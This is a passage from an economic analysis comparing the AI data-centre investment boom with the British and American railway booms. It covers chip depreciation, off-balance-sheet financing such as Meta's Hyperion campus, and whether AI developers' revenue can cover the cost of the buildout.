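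*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) describes a larger survey in which three in four of some 200 booms that required physical construction ended in a bust, with a median fall in share prices of 58% within three years. Warren and Gildea also say that AI has so far differed from past busts, in which companies built ahead of paying customers.

Surveys of this kind may overstate the danger, because people remember the booms that ended in disaster. Odlyzko found that standard works on financial manias ignored or misdescribed the British railway boom of the 1830s, which was huge and speculative but ended well.

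### The boom that collapsed and still paid

Railway shares rose steeply in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed, which makes the boom a bubble in the popular sense of the word. Economists use "bubble" to mean prices that an asset's likely earnings cannot justify. The boom was not a bubble in that sense, because the railways went on to earn enough to justify the investment.

For years the railway investment looked like a failure. Investors had paid £18.0 million into a group of the main lines, excluding three early ones with the best routes, but in January 1840 the market valued those holdings at £14.9 million. Shares in the Bristol and Exeter Railway, on which holders had paid £40, sold for £15. Some owners paid buyers to take their shares so that they could escape the remaining calls for money.

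Investors who kept their shares in the London and South Western Railway did well. By June 1835 an investor had paid £10 on a share that was then worth £5.50. If the same investor met every call and bought every new share on offer, he had put in £95.50 by the end of 1843 and owned shares worth £172. This line did better than most, but established railways were still paying an average of 4.3% on invested capital in early 1843, when 4% was about the least that investors would accept on a risky share. Returns then improved, but never approached the 10% to 15% that promoters had promised.

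A crash in AI share prices would not prove that the data centres were a bad investment. Wang and Chen (2026) argue in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that calling current prices a bubble in the economic sense requires an estimate of what the companies will eventually earn, which nobody knows. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of the market.

But the good returns on the railways of the 1830s depended on when an investor sold. Campbell and Turner's index of returns on Great Western shares, including dividends, rose from 1,000 in February 1843 to 1,817 two years later, but had fallen to 979 by March 1848. The older railways had joined in the Mania by building branches and buying other lines, and their profits fell along with the rest of the industry's. Odlyzko blames much of what followed on the success of the 1830s, because investors had seen one frightening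 collapse turn into a profit and in the 1840s they waited for it to happen again.

### What society gained

A railway could ruin its shareholders and still be useful. Roberts himself credits the 6,000-mile network left by the Mania with supporting Britain's long boom in the 1850s. In 1855, the *Economist* praised the railways as engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

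Economists have tried to measure how much railways benefited the United States by imagining the country without them. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel asked what it would have cost to move the farm goods of 1890 by wagon, river and canal instead. He included the cost of slower journeys, lost cargo and waterways that froze in winter. The extra cost was about $73 million for trade between regions and $248 million for trade within them, together 2.7% of gross national product. He thought new canals could have avoided a good part of this loss. Fogel wanted to show that railways were less indispensable than historians had assumed.

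Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) used land prices to estimate how much railways contributed to the American economy. They mapped the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties to measure each county's access to markets, then estimated how much farmland values rose as access improved between 1870 and 1890. They estimate that without railways, American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60% less, which they convert into an annual loss of 3.2% of national product. Extra canals would have made up little of that loss.

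The two methods give similar results, and both count only agriculture, so the full benefit was probably larger. The agricultural gain alone in 1890 was more than the roughly 2.5% of GDP invested in railways in an average year of the 1870s and 1880s. Much of this gain went to farmers, landowners and their customers, and it could continue after a railway went bankrupt because the track remained in place.

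Neither estimate shows that every line was worth building, though. Both compare the whole network with no network, while the warning is about the lines built last, in empty country or beside a competitor's track. Removing one of two parallel railways would have cost farmers far less than removing both.

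## Where the two arguments part: asset lifetimes, financing and demand

Patient shareholders in the railways of the 1830s recovered their money because the lines outlasted the crash and traffic kept growing. AI investors may not be able to recover theirs by waiting. That depends on how long the equipment stays useful, whether lenders can wait, and how soon customers pay enough to cover the cost.

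### How long the assets last

Paul Kedrosky compared AI spending with the railway peak, but he does not think the assets are alike. "These are not railroads," he wrote in an essay excerpted by Willison (2025). He argued that data centres are short-lived and that their owners must keep replacing the hardware to protect their margins.

The warning holds on this point only if chips lose their earning power before they have repaid their cost. The optimists' case requires chips to earn money quickly, but not to last as long as track.

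Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, with two-thirds ($27.3 billion) spent on computing equipment and the other $13.7 billion on buildings and power. If the computing equipment lasts six years and the rest lasts 30, they depreciate by $4.6 billion and $0.5 billion a year respectively. The total is about $5 billion a year, or 12% of the campus's cost, compared with 2.5% a year for an asset that lasts 40 years.

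These lifetimes are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the one for chips:

| Assumed life of computing equipment | Annual loss of value ($ billion) | Share of the $41 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9.6 | 23% |
| 4 years | 7.3 | 18% |
| 6 years | 5.0 | 12% |
| 8 years | 3.9 | 9% |

Cutting the assumed life of the buildings from 30 years to 20 raises the annual loss only from 12% to 13%. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) allows 25 years for power equipment and 20 for cooling, based on practice at a French supercomputing centre.

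A data centre that depreciates at 12% a year must earn 12% of its cost annually just to recover the investment, before it pays for electricity, staff or any return. The disappointing railways of the 1840s had revenue of 2.5% to 5% of their cost and kept running for decades. A data centre with revenue that low would never repay its builders. This comparison slightly overstates the railways' advantage, because they also wore out. In Ulmer's figures, about a third of American railway spending in the 1870s and 1880s only offset wear.

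Chips seldom break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a university cluster whose operators physically replaced well under 1% of their Nvidia A100 and H100 chips a year. Google and Microsoft kept older models in their clouds until seven to nine years after launch, then retired them for reasons other than chip failure.

The chips' most demanding use, training leading AI models, ends sooner. Across five recent chip designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last leading model trained on it. Owners can then use the chips to run finished models, but at lower prices. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports second-hand listings for the A100 at $1,900 in March 2026, nearly six years after its release and 84% below its original price. The V100, two years older, had lost 99%. A company that wrote off an A100 evenly over six years from its release would have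 valued it at almost nothing by then, so its resale price is consistent with a six-year life.

Rents are more informative, because they show what an old chip still earns. In December 2025, Mihir Kshirsagar argued in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that rents did not support chip lives of five or six years. The hourly rent for an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, had fallen by about 70% from a peak of over $8. Newer chips also do far more work per watt, so a data centre that is short of power can earn more by replacing chips that still function.

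Zeoli reports that rents on one-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that a cloud rental index had reached $3.28 by early September, up 22% in a month, because buyers could not get enough newer chips. The exact level is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October and $3.53 for advertised rates. All of these rents are far above Zeoli's estimated running cost of about $0.40 an hour.

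The rebound refutes the claim that three-year-old chips are nearly worthless, but it does not show that they will hold their value once new chips are plentiful.

The purchase date also matters. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself well before the end of the second year. At a rental price of $2.35 an hour, the same purchase would earn about $12,000 a year and take more than three years to pay back. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates a payback time of about one year for Nvidia's newer racks, but with a wide margin of error. It uses on-demand prices from October 2025, and a company renting out hundreds of thousands of chips could not count on getting those prices for all of them.

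Much of the public argument is about accounting. The large technology companies used to spread the cost of servers over three or four years and now use five or six, which raises reported profits. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the longer lifetimes will understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded, because companies with different replacement plans can reasonably choose different lifetimes and mistakes eventually show up in the accounts. Amazon shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five in 2025, and took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early.

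Zeoli's criticism is more convincing than Burry's because it holds even if chips do last six years. Chips earn most of their money early, but companies depreciate them by the same amount every year. A fast-growing fleet is mostly young, so it looks very profitable. He calculates that annual depreciation equals 31% of the cash a fleet earns if the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% if it stops growing. Reported margins would fall when the boom slowed, even if no chip failed and no rent dropped. Railway dividends were a similarly late warning in the 1840s.

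Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. He wants companies to publish enough information for investors to test each claim separately. The best evidence would be the rents on four- to six-year-old chips after the current shortage ends.

### Who supplies the money

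Railway companies raised their money from outsiders, through calls on shareholders in Britain and mostly through bonds in the United States. The hyperscalers began the AI boom with large profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. A company that pays from its own profits can lose the whole investment without defaulting. The warning of a financial crisis therefore holds only if the boom depends on borrowed money. The case for trillion-dollar spending can hold whether the money is borrowed or not, as long as somebody supplies it.

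*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, describes a shift from cash flow to debt in funding AI investment. Loans to AI-related companies from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to businesses, have grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. The bulletin's forecast for 2030 is $300 billion to $600 billion.

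These funds also charge AI companies about the same interest margin as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points against 6.1. Lenders therefore seem to regard AI as an ordinary risk, though shareholders have paid prices that only extraordinary profits would justify. Either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits.

The biggest companies are also reaching the limits of their own cash. In the third quarter of 2025, for the first time, they spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed their combined operating cash flow for all of 2026.

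The total hides differences between companies. Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion of cash between July and September 2026 (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*), and its capital spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Microsoft could therefore still cover both its capital spending and the $10.2 billion it returned to shareholders with cash from its operations.

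Some of the borrowing does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a data centre campus for Meta:

1. Meta planned a campus of about 2 gigawatts, at a cost of around $30 billion, and at first owned all of it.
2. It sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. The two companies hold the campus through a joint venture called Beignet.
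3. Beignet borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, about 90% of the value of the campus.
4. Meta agreed to rent the campus under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, when the debt falls due. At each renewal it can leave all or part of the site.
5. If Meta leaves, that part of the campus goes up for sale. Meta must make up the difference if the sale brings less than a guaranteed minimum.

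The guarantee gives lenders most of the security of a 20-year lease, while Meta keeps the right to leave after four years. Standard & Poor's rated the debt only one notch below Meta's own. Under American accounting rules, Meta records neither the later leases nor the guarantee as a liability, although it will certainly have to honour one or the other. In return, Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid, which adds over $5 billion to Meta's costs over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it as a software company, and would value it less if it carried the debts of an infrastructure company.

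The owners of the campus put in only about 10% of the money, the same proportion as the usual deposit on a railway share in 1845. A 10% fall in its value would wipe out their stake, and the lenders would then depend on Meta's guarantee. Across the hyperscalers, the rating agency Moody's, which Van Nieuwerburgh cites, counted about $970 billion of lease commitments, including $660 billion that did not appear on balance sheets.

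The debt in this deal probably paid for buildings and power rather than chips, since Hyperion's cost of $15 billion a gigawatt is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $13 billion for buildings and power alone. He finds that hyperscalers generally pay for computing equipment themselves, while outside lenders finance the longer-lived parts. Most of the depreciation risk therefore falls on the companies best able to bear it. Lenders still face the risk that a building designed for today's chips will be expensive to adapt.

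AI finance also lacks the weakness that brought down Jay Cooke, who lent a railway money that his depositors could withdraw at any time. Private credit funds mostly lock in their investors' money for four to eight years, and Beignet's bondholders cannot demand early repayment. If AI investments disappoint, falling bond prices and trouble raising money for the next campus are more likely than a run, though construction could still fall sharply.

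Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026 that it would be "premature" to conclude that AI finance threatens the financial system in the way past credit booms did. He worries about what could happen if demand weakened, because a few tenants support most of the debt and those tenants depend on a few AI developers. Aldasoro and colleagues call the risks to financial stability "moderate", and find that AI loans make up only about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending.

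That is a reasonable judgement for 2026, but it becomes less secure each year that spending exceeds cash flow. *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) lists the signals to watch: how fully customers use the data centres, how much cash the centres generate, whether investors keep buying the debt, and whether the sites get connected to power. A direct test will come in 2033, when Hyperion's first leases expire and Meta has to decide whether to stay.

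### Whether customers will pay enough

Revenue matters more than asset lifetimes or financing, because fast-growing sales can pay for short-lived chips and service large debts. British railway revenue grew too slowly, and in 1852 it was a quarter of what investors had counted on. Aschenbrenner's argument requires AI revenue to grow much faster.

He forecast in 2024 that a company like Google or Microsoft would reach AI revenue of $100 billion a year by about mid-2026. At first sight, this came true almost to the month. Lilly (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Bet Pays Off As Azure Hits $100B Amid Xbox Slump*, reported that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, passed $100 billion in annual revenue in July 2026. Moyo (2026), in *Azure cracks $100bn as AI boosts Microsoft cloud*, puts Google Cloud's revenue for the June quarter at $24.8 billion, an annual rate of $99 billion.

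But both businesses also sell storage, databases and ordinary computing, so their growth is a better guide to what AI has added. Azure's revenue in the September quarter was $33.2 billion, up 48% from a year earlier, an increase of about $43 billion at an annual rate. Google Cloud grew 82%, or about $45 billion at an annual rate. These are rough measures, because some AI revenue predates the past year and some of the growth has nothing to do with AI. They suggest that neither company had reached $100 billion from AI alone. Amazon's cloud business was further from that figure, with AI services revenue at an annual rate of just over $15 billion, according to a 2026 summary by MacroMicro.

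The AI developers have grown faster. *Fortune* reported in December 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. In July, Cahn repeated a rumour in *AI's $1.5T Question* that Anthropic's was $60 billion. A firmer figure comes from AI to ROI (2026), which reported that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, or about $44 billion a year, and its first quarterly operating profit. Together, the two developers' revenue was running at roughly $95 billion to $110 billion a year in the second half of 2026, about what Aschenbrenner had expected from a single company.

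Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to this total would count many sales twice. If a customer pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI pays Microsoft $80 for computing, the two companies report $180 of revenue, but the customer has spent only $100. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). At that rate, it pays Microsoft $40 billion a year, or four-fifths of its revenue. OpenAI must also pay its staff and other suppliers, so investors are probably funding part of Microsoft's growth.

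Sales through partners also make the developers' revenues harder to compare. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to the developers' models and share the revenue with them. Anthropic counts these sales in full, but OpenAI does not. *Axios* reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had included them in full.

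The developers' revenue also leaves out some demand. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories, including those inside Google and Meta, probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest is used for other work, such as choosing advertisements, whose value appears elsewhere in companies' accounts.

From 2024 to 2026, the five hyperscalers' capital spending exceeded its 2022 level by a total of about $940 billion. As a rough estimate, assets of that value lose about $115 billion a year if they depreciate at 12% annually. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would not cover that loss, even before they paid for electricity and staff. Some of those assets are not yet in use, and some serve other customers. Even so, AI revenue has to keep growing quickly for the existing investment to be profitable, let alone the investment planned for 2027.

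Wachter and Wachter instead approach demand by asking what companies must believe about AI to invest as much as they do. In their model, a company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar spent only just earns back its cost. If AI equipment becomes twice as productive, the company will want twice as much of it. The growth in the amount companies want therefore shows how much they think productivity has risen.

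The calculation starts in 2022, when the five firms invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the 2022 investment only replaced it, so the firms owned four times $155 billion, or $620 billion. Actual and forecast investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. The firms would spend that much, including replacements for worn-out equipment, if they wanted a stock of about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times what they had. In the model, this implies that they expect AI to be 2.7 times as productive.

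The factor depends on how long chips last. If they last six years instead of four, the same formula gives 2.3, because the firms would have started with more equipment and needed to replace less. If they last three years, it gives 3.0. All three lifetimes imply a large increase.

The method measures what companies believe, because it assumes that they invest only what they expect to earn back. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be collectively too optimistic, as telecoms companies were about fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Companies may also overbuild because each expects to win a market that cannot be profitable for them all. When the economists repeat the calculation for each firm, the implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle.

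The same reasoning would have failed in 1847, because it wrongly treats high capital spending as evidence that the spending will pay. British railway investment had risen ninefold in four years, and a model of this kind would have implied that railways had become far more productive. Investors believed something similar, and most of the new lines disappointed them.

AI's recent growth is better evidence for the optimists. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers' revenue has been tripling each year, while British railway revenue took seven years to grow two and a half times. If the developers' revenue triples again, it will reach around $300 billion by the second half of 2027. If the hyperscalers spend as much in 2027 as Wachter and Wachter estimate, their AI assets will be losing about $230 billion in value a year. Revenue of $300 billion from final customers would cover that loss and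 leave something for running costs. If revenue only doubled, to about $200 billion, it would not cover even the loss, and the hyperscalers would need money from their other businesses or from lenders to keep building.
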